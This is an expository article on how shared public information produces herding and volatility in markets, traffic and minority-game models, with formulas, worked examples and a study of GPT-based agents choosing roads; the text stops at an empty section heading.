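# Shared public information, herding and the volatility of markets and other decentralised systems

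## Why agents who see the same thing can move together

In a decentralised system, such as road traffic or a stock market, many agents (people, firms or computer programs) each decide for themselves, and nobody sets the total. The agents often consult the same information before they decide, such as a traffic forecast or a published price, so their decisions become correlated even if they never communicate. Economists, physicists and traffic engineers have studied how this correlation affects the total. In some conditions the total swings much more than it would if everyone had acted on separate information, while in others the shared information steadies it because agents use it to coordinate or to correct their own mistakes.

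Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, produced both effects in one game. Fifty agents, each a separate call to the same GPT language model, chose every day between two identical roads. A trip took close to 100 minutes if nearly everyone picked the same road, and 60 minutes if they split evenly. With no broadcast, the agents knew only their own recent trips. Almost all of them changed roads each morning, so the crowd moved back and forth and the average trip took 96 minutes. A daily message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before cut the average to 64 minutes. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning to the message that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96 per cent of the agents stayed on one road, apparently because each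 expected the others to leave it. At a split of 47 to 3, any of the 47 could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by switching. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged about 62 minutes.

The daily message is a public signal, meaning information that every agent observes in the same form. A private signal, such as an analyst's own visit to a factory, reaches only one agent, and its errors are independent of those in other agents' signals. Signals usually concern a fundamental, the true value or state that the agents are trying to estimate. For a share, the fundamental is roughly the stream of dividends the company will pay. The road game has almost no fundamental, since the roads are identical and the only unknown is what the other drivers will do.

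Each agent's choice counts as +1 (buy, or take the first road) or −1 (sell, or take the second), and the sum over all N agents is the net action A. Volatility here means the variance of A divided by the number of agents, σ²/N, which equals 1 when each agent flips a fair coin. For markets, it means the variance of price changes. The two measures are connected because orders affect prices. Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model*, assume that over a month or longer the price moves in proportion to the imbalance between buying and selling pressure. Under that assumption, if the variance of the imbalance quadruples, so does the variance of the price changes it causes.

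### How small correlations add up

Suppose each agent is equally likely, over time, to choose +1 or −1. Each choice then has mean zero and variance 1. The variance of A is the sum of the N separate variances and the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. If the average correlation between two agents is ρ, this gives σ² = N + N(N − 1)ρ, or per agent:

σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ

If 100 agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, any two make the same choice 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for coin-flippers. This difference would be hard to notice by watching two agents, but in the sum of all 100 choices it raises σ²/N to 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, almost six times the coin-flip level. With 10,000 agents and the same correlation, σ²/N is about 501.

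The law of total variance shows where the growth comes from. Let S be the public signal, and suppose that once S is fixed the agents choose independently, with an average choice m(S) between −1 and +1. The variance of A then splits into two parts:

σ² = N · E[1 − m(S)²] + N² · Var[m(S)]

The first part comes from differences between agents, such as private errors and whims, and grows in proportion to N because independent deviations mostly cancel. The second comes from the common response to S and grows in proportion to N² because nothing cancels it. If each of 100 agents buys with a probability of about 61 per cent after good news, and sells with the same probability after bad news, ρ is 0.05. The independent part then contributes 95 to the variance and the common part 500. With 200 agents, these figures are 190 and 2,000.

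The correlation can also be negative. Its lowest possible value is −1/(N − 1), about −0.01 for 100 agents, and at that value A does not vary at all. Agents who reliably do the opposite of one another can therefore keep the total steadier than if each flipped a coin, and a shared signal sometimes helps them do this. This happens under some conditions in the minority game, a model in which agents win by picking the less popular of two options.

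The same arithmetic applies to the road game. In the cost formula that Ezaki and colleagues give, the average trip takes 60 + 40 · E[A²]/N² minutes, so fifty coin-flippers would need 60.8 minutes. The 64 minutes under the plain message correspond to a value of E[A²]/N of about 5, and the 95 minutes under the warning to about 44. For the groups of 20 people the value was close to 1, the coin-flip level. However, E[A²] equals the variance only if A averages zero. It roughly did with no broadcast, when the crowd swung from one road to the other. Under the warning, only 7 per cent of agents changed roads from one day to the next, so the day-to-day variance was small even though the imbalance was nearly as large as it could be. If either road is equally likely to end up as the crowded one, the variance across many repetitions of the game is as large as for a swinging crowd, and the implied correlation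 is about 0.87.

### Common response, imitation and the wish to match

Herding means that many agents act alike, which can happen for quite different reasons. The simplest is a common response to one signal. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives the example of a sudden rise in interest rates. Shares become less attractive, so many investors sell, and each would have sold without knowing what the others did. *Complex Cooperative Behaviour in Range-Free Frustrated Many-Body Systems* (Sherrington, 2008) places this in a general class of physical and social systems where common information has the effect that direct interaction has in other systems.

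Agents can imitate each other only if they see each other's actions. Bikhchandani and Sharma say an investor imitates if she would have invested on her own judgement but holds back when she finds that others have decided against it, or the reverse. In their example, 20 of 100 investors privately think a new market is worth entering and 80 do not. If they pooled their opinions, they would all stay out. But if the first few to decide happen to come from the 20, some of the 80 may take those decisions as evidence and follow, and in the end most of the 100 invest.

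An agent may also gain from matching others, whatever their actions reveal about the fundamental. A depositor in a bank run gains by withdrawing because others are withdrawing. Under some pay schemes, a fund manager may be safer holding what other managers hold. Bikhchandani and Sharma list the manager's incentive as a reason for imitation, but the motive to match others is worth separating from imitation because an agent can act on it without observing them, using a public signal to guess what they will do.

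These causes are hard to tell apart in trading records. Every share that one investor buys another investor sells, so the whole market can never be a herd, and researchers have to look for a smaller group whose members trade in the same direction. But if interest rates fall abroad and foreign investors move money into a country whose own residents are not allowed to invest elsewhere, the foreigners look like a buying herd and the residents like a selling herd, though no one has copied anyone. A researcher can try to remove the effect of public news and see whether any correlation remains. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that data on holdings and prices can show much more than that, because they do not record what investors expected.

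The same authors call common response "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient, whereas imitation need not be. But common response does not seem to be efficient in every case. The agents in the road game could not see one another's choices, yet they responded alike to one message, and their trips took 50% longer than they would have on evenly used roads.

### Warranted and excess volatility

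Correlated responses do not necessarily cause instability. If a company announces that its dividends will be permanently 10 per cent higher, and every trader understands this correctly, they all revise their valuations together. The price rises by about 10 per cent and stays there. The traders' responses are almost perfectly correlated, but the news justifies the whole price change. Excess volatility is price movement beyond what news about fundamentals can justify.

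Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes*, found a way to put a ceiling on the warranted part. Let p* be the price that perfect foresight would have set, the discounted value of the dividends that companies later paid. If the actual price p is the best possible forecast of p*, then the forecast error, p* − p, must be uncorrelated with p; otherwise traders could use the correlation to improve the forecast. The variance of p* is then the variance of p plus the variance of the error. It follows that

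σ(p) ≤ σ(p*)

where σ is the standard deviation. A good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts. In American data for 1871 to 1979, with the long-run growth trend removed, Shiller measured 50.1 for the Standard and Poor's index against 9.0 for p*. For a version of the Dow Jones index from 1928 the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. Across his tests, prices moved five to thirteen times too much.

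The calculation assumes a constant discount rate, so Shiller considered whether changing rates could reconcile the theory with the data. For the longer series, expected real interest rates would have had to range from about −4 to 13.5 per cent, which he thought implausible. Another possible explanation is that investors reasonably feared disasters that never happened. Shiller doubted this but could not rule it out, because he fitted the growth path afterwards and investors did not know it in advance.

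More recently, Kurth and colleagues fitted a market model to monthly prices going back to about 1800. They estimated that price volatility, again in standard deviations, was about four times that of fundamental value for stock indices and commodities, six times for currencies and fourteen times for bonds. The bond figure is high mainly because the fundamental value of bonds hardly moves. The exact ratios depend on the model, because fundamental value can't be observed directly and the researchers used the model to infer it from prices.

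Neither result shows that shared information is the cause. Kurth and colleagues attribute most of the short-run excess to "noise traders", their category for every trade their model cannot explain by value or past price trends. But the variance identity suggests that if these traders were numerous, small and independent, their orders would largely cancel. Noise that moves a whole index must therefore come either from a few very large traders or from many whose errors are correlated.

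Agents may make correlated errors because they learn from the same data. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) describes a market of risk-neutral investors who use the same past record to estimate how dividends depend on many observable variables, then set the price equal to their forecast. Their method is sensible and they do not copy one another, but the record is too short to estimate so many relationships accurately, so they all make the same error. That error carries into the price, which then moves more than fundamentals justify.

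### What decides whether the total swings

A shared signal can steady the total of agents' actions or leave an excess, depending on whether agents gain by acting alike or differently, how accurate the signal is, and whether the outcome affects the next signal.

Actions are strategic complements if an agent gains more from an action when others take it too, and strategic substitutes if the agent gains less. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) use investment in a new industry as an example of complements, since each firm's project is more profitable if others also invest. Investors then want to predict what others will do, and a public signal helps more with this than a private one, so they give it more weight than its accuracy alone would justify. When actions are substitutes, agents want to act differently from each other, so they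 rely more on private signals. Noise in a public signal moves everyone together and makes the aggregate volatile, while noise in private signals scatters individuals around an average that barely changes.

Roads are a case of substitutes, because drivers want to avoid each other. To spread out, they must "coordinate to differentiate", as Kets (2007) puts it in *The minority game*, and this is difficult when they all reason alike. If all commuters believe that the others will take road A, none of them takes it, so the belief is false. Reasoning alike would help them if they wanted to meet. Markets contain both situations, since a trader pays more for a share that others have already bought and profits if they buy it after her.

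Accuracy matters more for a public signal than for a private one. Suppose 100 analysts each make a forecast with an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the average of the forecasts has an error variance of 0.01. If all 100 repeat a single published forecast with an error variance of 1, the average also has an error variance of 1. A public signal can still help by correcting private mistakes, and a very accurate one will. But Angeletos and Pavan point out that greater precision also leads investors to rely less on their private information. Total investment may then follow the fundamental less closely and the remaining public noise more closely.

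Feedback arises when agents' reactions change what the signal measures. In the experiments in *Volatile Decision Dynamics* (Helbing, Schönhof and Kern, 2002), groups of nine people chose repeatedly between two options whose payoffs fell as more people chose them. On average the groups found the balanced split, but they did not stay there. After a calm period, one player would try the other option, which changed the payoffs. Others then responded at the same time, and usually more people switched than were needed to restore the balance. The calm periods grew longer over hundreds of rounds, as players learned not to disturb a good split.

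Delay makes this worse, because agents keep correcting an imbalance that no longer exists. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models drivers who choose between two identical roads using travel times from an app. If the information is current, a small difference in traffic between the roads dies away. If it is old, drivers keep joining the road that used to be faster, because the app does not yet show that it has filled up, and traffic oscillates between the roads. These oscillations shrink when the delay is short, but beyond a critical delay they grow until one road holds so many cars that fewer leave it than enter. Almost every new driver then picks the other road, which jams as well.

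## How a shared record of past outcomes creates crowds

Agents can overshoot even with accurate, current information, because many of them may draw the same conclusion from it. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) illustrates this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every week 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know past attendance but not one another's plans. A forecast that everyone believes will be wrong, as when commuters all expect a road to be busy and so leave it empty.

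Arthur simulated 100 agents and gave each of them several simple predictors from a common stock. After a week with 35 visitors, one predictor might forecast 35 again, another might forecast 65 (the mirror image around 50), and a third might repeat the figure from five weeks before. Each agent followed whichever of their predictors had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average settled at 60. On average, 40 per cent of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 visitors and the rest forecast fewer, although the agents kept changing which ones they used. Arthur explained that imbalances correct themselves. If 70 per cent of the forecasts stayed above 60 for long, only about 30 people would come, and agents would switch to predictors that gave numbers near 30.

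According to *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, 2013), the average attendance of 60 came from Arthur's use of an unbiased stock of predictors, and other stocks do not always produce it. The average also leaves out swings in attendance. A bar with 20 visitors one week and 100 the next averages 60, even though it has unused room the first week and is overcrowded the second.

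### The rules of the minority game

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem to make its swings easier to study. They replaced the limit of 60 with a rule that the smaller side wins, and the attendance figures with a record of which side had won. This version is called the minority game.

1. An odd number N of agents each choose +1 or −1, so one side is always smaller.
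2. Before choosing, all agents see the same public signal, the winning side in each of the last m rounds. There are P = 2^m possible histories of this length.
3. At the start, each agent draws a few strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. A strategy is a lookup table with one row for each possible history, and each row contains a choice of +1 or −1. There are 2^P possible tables, which is 16 for m = 2, 256 for m = 3 and more than four billion for m = 5.
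4. In each round, agents use whichever of their tables has the highest score, and toss a coin if there is a tie.
5. The choices add up to the net action A, and the agents on the smaller side win.
6. Every table that had the winning side in the relevant row gains a point, even if its owner did not use it. These points are "virtual" because they record what the table would have earned. The new result then joins the history and the oldest one drops out.

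The agents have two tables each in what follows, unless stated otherwise.

In a common variant, an agent who chooses a receives a payoff of −aA, so that a small minority earns more than a large one. The payoffs of all agents then add up to −A². Since A averages zero, its variance is the population's average loss per round. The loss is smallest when the agents split as evenly as an odd number allows. As Kets explains, every such split is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by switching sides alone. But seven agents can split this way in 70 different arrangements, and the rules favour none of them. The only equilibrium in which all agents behave alike is for each to flip a fair coin. This gives σ²/N = 1, a natural benchmark because identical agents achieve it if none of them can outguess the rest.

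The two choices can stand for buying and selling. *Financial market models with global interactions* (2003), a textbook chapter, shows why a trader might want to be in the minority. Suppose she has 100 in cash and orders one share when the price is 10. If most other traders are selling, the price falls to 9 before her order goes through, and she has 101 after selling the share at 10. If most are buying, she pays 11 and has 99 after selling at 10. This assumes she sells the share immediately after buying it. A trader who holds the share longer can profit from a rising price along with the majority, so the basic game covers only part of what happens in a market.

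### Five rounds by hand

The shortest useful history has m = 1, so agents know only which side won the last round. Let +1 mean going to the bar and −1 staying at home. There are two possible histories and four possible tables.

| Table | Choice if "go" won last | Choice if "stay" won last |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | go | go |
| Always stay | stay | stay |
| Repeat | go | stay |
| Change | stay | go |

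This example has seven agents. Six of them each hold a different one of the six possible pairs of two different tables. The seventh holds "always go" and "always stay", the same pair as one of the others. All scores start at zero, and "go" won the round before the game began. When agents have to toss coins, the coins fall as evenly as possible.

| Round | Last winner | Go | Stay | A | Winner | Scores afterwards (always go, always stay, repeat, change) |
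|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go | 4 | 3 | +1 | stay | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | stay | 3 | 4 | −1 | go | 1, 1, 0, 2 |
| 3 | go | 2 | 5 | −3 | go | 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| 4 | go | 4 | 3 | +1 | stay | 2, 2, 1, 3 |
| 5 | stay | 5 | 2 | +3 | stay | 2, 3, 2, 3 |

In round 1 the agents have no basis for choosing and split almost evenly. Staying wins, so the two tables that prescribe staying after "go" gain a point. The agents next face the same history in round 3. Four of them now stay at home regardless of the coin tosses, and one of the two coin-tossers joins them, bringing the total to five, so staying loses. By round 4 staying after "go" has won once and lost once, and the split is nearly even again. Similarly, after "stay", going wins narrowly in round 2 and attracts too many agents in round 5.

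The scores contain a small error, which Kets also describes, because agents rate the tables they did not use as if their own choice had no effect on the result. In round 1, "always stay" gained a point because three agents stayed and four went, so staying won. If one of the four who went had used that table, four would have stayed and staying would have lost.

### Why the last winner attracts too many

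In 1999 Savit, Manuca and Riolo calculated the size of this overshoot in a large population in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*. When a history first appears, the scores favour neither response, and the imbalance is roughly √N, as it would be if agents flipped coins. Suppose +1 wins. Every table with +1 in that row gains a point. When the history comes up again, an agent chooses −1 only if both their tables have −1 in that row, which has a probability of one in four. So about 75 per cent of agents choose +1, and it loses. The net action is about N/2, or 50 in a population of 101.

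The tables with −1 in that row then gain a point, which restores the balance, so the agents split nearly evenly again on the third appearance. Physicists use the term anti-persistence for this tendency of a history to have opposite winners on successive appearances. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, describe its most regular form, a cycle of 2 · 2^m rounds in which every history appears twice, once with each winner. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki (2011), in *Mesoscopic approach to minority games in herd regime*, found such cycles in simulations. With 401 agents and m = 1, the net action was most strongly correlated with its own value four rounds earlier. With 1,601 agents and m = 2, the interval was eight rounds. When payoffs were proportional to A, the largest imbalances were half the population, equivalent to a split of 75 to 25 per cent.

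These agents have all read the record correctly, since +1 did win last time, and a single agent acting on this would hardly change the result. But half the population would have chosen +1 anyway, and another quarter switches to it at the same time for the same reason.

The estimate of 75 per cent is for one history by itself. In a real game, a table's score also includes points from all the other histories, and a table that did well after this one may have done badly after others. The more histories there are, the less a single result affects how an agent ranks their two tables, so fewer agents switch together. The length of the record therefore strongly affects volatility.

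### Volatility at different history lengths

Savit and colleagues simulated populations of 11 to 1,001 agents, usually for 10,000 rounds. For 101 agents they ran 32 games at each value of m. With a short history, A varied much more than it would for coin-flippers. Volatility then fell as m increased, reached its lowest point at m = 6, and rose slowly back towards the coin-flip level. Other population sizes gave curves of the same shape, and these curves nearly coincided when the researchers plotted σ²/N against

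α = P/N = 2^m/N

the number of possible histories per agent. If both the number of histories and the number of agents double, σ²/N hardly changes.

The table below gives values for 101 agents, with the standard deviation of A in the last column. The values for m = 2 and m = 10 come from approximate formulas in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, by Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, converted to choices of +1 and −1. The value for m = 6 comes from the solution for very large populations that Chakraborti and colleagues set out, and the value for m = 5 comes from simulations by Savit and colleagues.

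| m | Possible histories | α | σ²/N | Typical size of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 4.1 to 8.3 | 20 to 29 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | below 1 | below 10 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 | about 0.2 | about 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | about 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Coin flips | | | 1 | 10 |

In the same large-population solution, the system's behaviour changes at a critical value of α, which is 0.3374 for agents with two tables. At that value σ²/N is about 0.11, a ninth of the coin-flip level. Chakraborti and colleagues show that in small populations the minimum of σ²/N is shallower and lies at a higher α. Since m must be a whole number, the closest values for 101 agents are m = 5, which puts α just below the critical value, and m = 6, which puts it well above. The lowest volatility in the simulations came at m = 6.

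Volatility also grows faster with the size of the population below the critical value than above it. Savit and colleagues found that the variance of A grew in proportion to N² at m = 3, but only in proportion to N at m = 16. In the terms of the previous section, the variance comes mainly from common responses at m = 3 and from independent differences between agents at m = 16. Below the critical value, results also varied widely between runs that differed only in which tables the agents had drawn, so a single simulation there is a poor guide to the typical result.

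Challet and Zhang's first simulations, with 1,001 players and m = 6, 8 and 10, covered only part of the curve. The swings shrank as m rose, and Challet and Zhang concluded that players with "larger brains" cope better with one another. That is correct while α is low, but a much longer history would have brought the swings back up to the coin-flip level. The dip does not seem to depend on the minority game's simplifications, since *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* mentions a volatility curve of similar shape in the El Farol problem.

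### Crowds and anticrowds

All agents calculate scores from the same record, so those who hold the same table give it the same score. If it is the best table each of them has, they all use it and form a crowd that makes the same choice without communicating. Agents who use the opposite table, which has the other choice in every row, form the anticrowd, and each of them cancels the effect of one crowd member. In *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* (1998), Johnson, Hart and Hui proposed that volatility depends on the difference in size between the crowd and the anticrowd.

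"Always go" and "always stay" are opposites, and so are "repeat" and "change". In round 3 of the seven-agent example above, two agents use "always go" and two use "always stay", so their choices cancel. The other three use "change" and none uses "repeat", so nothing offsets their choices and the net action is −3.

With longer histories, most pairs of tables are neither identical nor opposite. Hart and colleagues therefore work with a reduced set of 2^(m+1) tables, in which any two are either exact opposites or agree in exactly half their rows. Simulations with this set have almost the same volatility as simulations with all possible tables. Tables that agree in half their rows are uncorrelated, so the variances of the different crowd-anticrowd pairs simply add up:

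σ² = Σ (n_R − n_R̄)²

Here n_R is the number of agents who use table R, n_R̄ is the number who use its opposite, and the sum runs over the 2^m pairs.

For m = 2 the reduced set has eight tables. An agent uses the highest-scoring table if at least one of its two draws was that table, which has a probability of 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64. It uses the lowest-scoring table only if it drew that table twice, which has a probability of 1/64. These two tables are opposites, because one gains a point whenever the other does not. With 101 agents, the crowd is therefore larger than its anticrowd by 14/64 of the population, or about 22 agents. The differences for the other three pairs are about 16, 9 and 3. Squaring the four differences, adding them and dividing by 101 gives a σ²/N of about 8.3, the upper figure in the table. This figure assumes that the most popular tables always have the highest scores. If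 popularity were unrelated to which tables are opposites, the result would be 4.1. Most simulated games fall between the two.

At m = 5 there are 64 tables in the reduced set, and the picture changes. Hart and colleagues found that the opposite of the most popular table was usually popular too, so the crowd and the anticrowd were of similar size and largely cancelled. At m = 10 there are 2,048 tables and the agents hold only 202 between them. Two agents rarely use the same table or opposite ones, so they act almost independently. The formula for this range is

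σ²/N ≈ 1 − (2N − 1)/2^(m+1)

which gives 0.90 for 101 agents.

These calculations match simulated volatility closely for all history lengths. For the middle range, however, Hart and colleagues used the simulations to measure how popular the opposite of a popular table tends to be. Their account explains why volatility is low once crowds and anticrowds are about equal, but it does not derive that equality from the rules. The two groups probably become equal because a crowd tends to put itself in the majority, so its table loses points and the opposite one gains them. Some agents then switch away from the crowd's table. With few tables, so many switch at once that a new crowd replaces the old one, but with enough tables, the switches are smaller and more scattered, and the two groups can even out.

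More tables per agent make crowds more likely. Challet and Zhang gave each of 1,001 players between two and nine tables at m = 5, and players generally did worse the more tables they had. Those with many tables switched more often, because another table had usually just moved ahead.

### What the history still predicts

The critical value of α also separates games in which the public history helps to predict the next winner from games in which it does not. Let μ stand for one of the P histories, and ⟨A|μ⟩ for the average net action in the rounds that follow it. Predictability is

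H = (1/P) Σ ⟨A|μ⟩²

H is zero if the two sides balance on average after every history, and positive if −1 tends to win after one history and +1 after another. Physicists call the range below the critical value, where H is zero, the symmetric phase, and the range above it, where H is positive, the asymmetric phase.

Savit and colleagues tested this in a game with 101 agents who each looked back four rounds (m = 4). Each side won half the time after each of the 16 possible four-round histories, so the agents could learn nothing useful from them. But when the researchers sorted the same results by the last five rounds, some histories did favour one side, which shows that the agents had removed only the information that their own tables could use. Some agents won significantly more than half the time when m was 6 or more, but none did when m was lower.

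Savit and colleagues call the low-α phase efficient, in the financial sense that traders cannot profit from public information. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* calls the same phase "maladaptive". Both names fit, since competition among the agents has removed every usable pattern, and most of the time the agents win fewer times in total than they would by flipping coins. At m = 5 the history was also useless for prediction, yet volatility was below the coin-flip level. So knowing that a public record has no usable patterns is not enough to tell whether the total is steady.

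H can be zero even when a clear pattern exists. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki point out that if the winner after a given history strictly alternates each time that history recurs, each side wins half the time and H does not detect the pattern. An observer who remembered the last winner after that history could predict the next one, but the agents cannot, because their tables have only one fixed choice for each history.

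Comparing the number of conditions the agents must meet with the number of quantities they can adjust partly explains the critical point. For H to be zero, the average net action must be zero after each of the P histories, which gives P conditions. Each of the N agents can adjust one quantity to help meet them, the share of rounds in which they use their first table instead of their second. This share must stay between zero and one, and Chakraborti and colleagues explain that some agents reach these limits and never change tables again. At the critical point, about 66 per cent of agents are stuck in this way. The remaining 34 per cent are just enough to meet the conditions, so the critical value of P/N is 0.34, rather than the 1 that would be expected if every agent could keep adjusting.

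This also helps to explain why learning does not remove the swings. Chakraborti and colleagues show that the agents' adjustments push H towards its minimum, but H depends only on the average net action after each history. A net action of +50 after one appearance of a history and −50 after the next averages to zero, just as two even splits do. When there are many more agents than histories, the agents can bring all these averages to zero in many ways, which leaves them free to move together on any one appearance.

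At large α the problem is different. An agent's two random tables agree in about half their rows, so the agent has no choice to make for those histories. These fixed actions add up to an imbalance that varies with the history, and there are too many histories for the agents to correct every imbalance. According to the large-population formulas, about half the variance of A for 101 agents at m = 10 is predictable from the history. An outsider who had seen each of the 1,024 histories many times could profit from this, but the agents can exploit little of it because they have only two tables each.

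### A richer record and a larger audience

All agents see the whole record at every point on the volatility curve. The quantity that varies along the curve is α, the number of different situations the record can distinguish relative to the number of agents who respond to it. α rises when the signal has more possible values and falls when more agents use the same signal.

Suppose that 101 agents use a record of the last six rounds. Their α is 0.63, and their volatility is about a fifth of the coin-flip level. If 900 more agents join and use the same record, α falls to 0.064, and the formulas of Hart and colleagues give a σ²/N between about 2.6 and 5.2. The record is as accurate as before, but each table now has so many users that crowds form. To return to the earlier α, the agents would need to look back another three or four rounds. This is not quite the same as giving more people access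 to a published figure, because in the basic game the newcomers increase the population as well as the audience.

An agent in a crowded game can also benefit individually from using a longer history. Challet and Zhang let 1,001 players with memories of one to ten rounds compete in the same game, with five tables each. Those with longer memories won more often on average, although the advantage levelled off at about six rounds. In another experiment, copies of the best player regularly replaced the worst, and a copy's memory could become slightly longer or shorter. Players started with m = 2, and their average memory grew for some time before settling, at a higher level in a population of 1,001 than in one of 101.

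However, a richer record is not necessarily more informative. The minority game has no fundamental for agents to estimate, and Yeung and Zhang report that volatility is almost the same if all agents see a random string instead of the true history. More possible histories can reduce the swings by allowing agents to differ in more ways, but only if the agents do differ. In one of Challet and Zhang's simulations, exact copies of the best player gradually replaced everyone else. The players then shared the same tables as well as the same record, and the swings became enormous. When the researchers let each copy draw one new table at random, the swings shrank over time instead.

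## Which features of the minority game produce the swings

In the basic minority game, all agents see the same true record, switch at once to whichever of their tables has the higher score, ignore their own effect on the result, and must play every round. Physicists have changed these assumptions one at a time to find out which cause the swings.

### A shared history need not be true

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1999), Cavagna drew a random string of m results before each round and showed it to all agents in place of the real record. The agents looked up this random history in their tables, which still gained points according to which side actually won. With 101 agents, volatility was nearly the same as in the original game at every history length. The large swings at small m and the dip below the coin-flip level both remained. When Cavagna gave each agent a different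 random history, both disappeared, and volatility matched the coin-flip level at every m.

The history therefore serves mainly as a label that determines which row of their tables all agents use. The crowd overshoots when the same label returns, whether or not the label describes the past. Economists call a signal a "sunspot" if it has no bearing on payoffs but affects the outcome because people respond to it. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina add in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* (1999) that belief in such a signal can confirm itself, because the outcome comes to depend on the label if agents act differently under different labels.

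Challet and Marsili found in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* (2000) that true and random histories give different results above the critical value of α, so Cavagna's conclusion that memory was irrelevant was too strong. In that range, one side tends to win after certain histories, and each outcome becomes part of the next history. If +1 usually wins after three wins for +1, for example, the record often stays at "+1, +1, +1". Some histories then come up much more often than others, so the agents in effect face fewer of them. This acts like a lower α, and because volatility rises with α in this range, the true record produces smaller swings than a random one.

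Below the critical value, Challet and Marsili found no difference between the true record and random histories. Ho, Man and colleagues found one in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game* (2005), which simulated up to 3,232 agents. Once α was below about 0.2, the true record gave higher volatility than random histories, and the gap widened as the population grew. They attribute the gap to the true record's regular cycle, in which each history appears twice, with a different winner each time. At the end of the cycle the scores are nearly level again, so few agents have a lasting preference for one table and most remain ready to switch. Random histories come up irregularly, so the scores can drift further apart and more agents stay with one table.

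*Effective memory of the minority game* (Hung and Liaw, 2006) also reports a substantial difference at low α, but *Influence of external information in the minority game* (de Cara and Guinea, 2003) found none with 1,001 agents. De Cara and Guinea may have missed it because results vary widely between runs at low α and they averaged over 100 random allocations of tables, compared with 1,000 for Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues' simulations also show an exception to the rule that volatility depends only on α. With the true record and α below about 0.2, σ²/N kept rising with the number of agents even when α stayed the same.

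These corrections change the size of the swings but leave Cavagna's contrast between shared and separate histories intact.

### How fast agents react

Marsili and Challet, in *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* (2000), show the effect of fast reactions in a game with no history and no tables. Each agent keeps one number Δ, which measures how much better +1 has done than −1. After each round it changes by −A/N, so it rises if most agents chose −1. An agent chooses +1 with probability

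½ [1 + tanh(ΓΔ)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The learning rate Γ sets how strongly agents respond to a given difference in past success. If Γ is close to zero they nearly flip a coin, and if it is infinite they always take the choice that has done better.

If all agents start with Δ = 0, they always have the same Δ, because they all see the same A. In a large population the net action is then close to N tanh(ΓΔ). Writing y for ΓΔ gives

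y(t + 1) = y(t) − Γ tanh y(t)

For small y, tanh y is almost equal to y, so each round multiplies y by about 1 − Γ. With Γ = 1.8, an imbalance of 10 per cent of the population in one direction becomes about 8 per cent in the other, then 6 per cent in the first, and dies away. With Γ = 2.5, an imbalance of 10 per cent becomes 15 per cent in the other direction and keeps growing. The critical learning rate is therefore 2. Above it, the population ends up alternating between two opposite imbalances. For Γ = 2.5, the equation predicts that about 86 per cent of agents will be on one side in one round and on the other side in the next. With 101 agents, this makes σ²/N about 51. Because the imbalance is a fixed share of the population, the variance of A grows in proportion to N².

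Marsili and Challet also derived a critical rate for the game with histories and two tables per agent:

Γ_c = 4 / [(1 − Q)(1 + √α)²]

Q measures how strongly agents favour one of their tables. It is 0 if they use both equally and 1 if each uses only one. When there are very few histories per agent, Γ_c is about 4, twice its value in the simple game. This is because, for any given history, half the agents have the same choice in both tables and cannot react. Γ_c rises to about 7 at the critical α, above which no learning rate produces the instability. The original game has an infinite learning rate, so it is past the threshold whenever α is below the critical value.

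In *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game* (2001), Marsili and Challet worked out what this does to volatility. Above the critical α, the learning rate makes no difference. Below it, volatility rises with the learning rate, and for small Γ it is approximately

σ²/N ≈ ½(1 − Q) · [1 + Γ(1 − Q + α(1 − 3Q)) / (4α)]

If α is 0.1 and agents start with no preference between their tables, Q is about 0.11. Volatility is then about 0.44 for extremely slow learners and 0.55 for Γ = 0.1, so even a crowded game can be steadier than coin-flipping if agents react slowly. An agent's two tables agree for about half the histories, so its choice is fixed in those cases, and over time the agents' fixed choices balance one another. Random variation comes only from the histories for which an agent's tables differ.

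In this model, learning more slowly means choosing more randomly, since an agent with a low Γ often uses the table with the lower score. This randomness reduces the swings in a crowded game because it keeps agents from all switching tables after the same result. Strong initial preferences also reduce the swings when agents learn slowly. For a fixed number of histories, the variance of A stays constant as more agents join if they start with a very strong preference for one of their tables, but grows in proportion to N without such preferences. Fast learners soon lose any benefit from initial preferences because their scores fluctuate by much more than the initial difference between them.

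The formula for Γ_c leaves out the random variation in the agents' choices and in the order of the histories. In simulations the change is gradual but happens close to the predicted value of Γ_c.

### Agents who allow for their own effect

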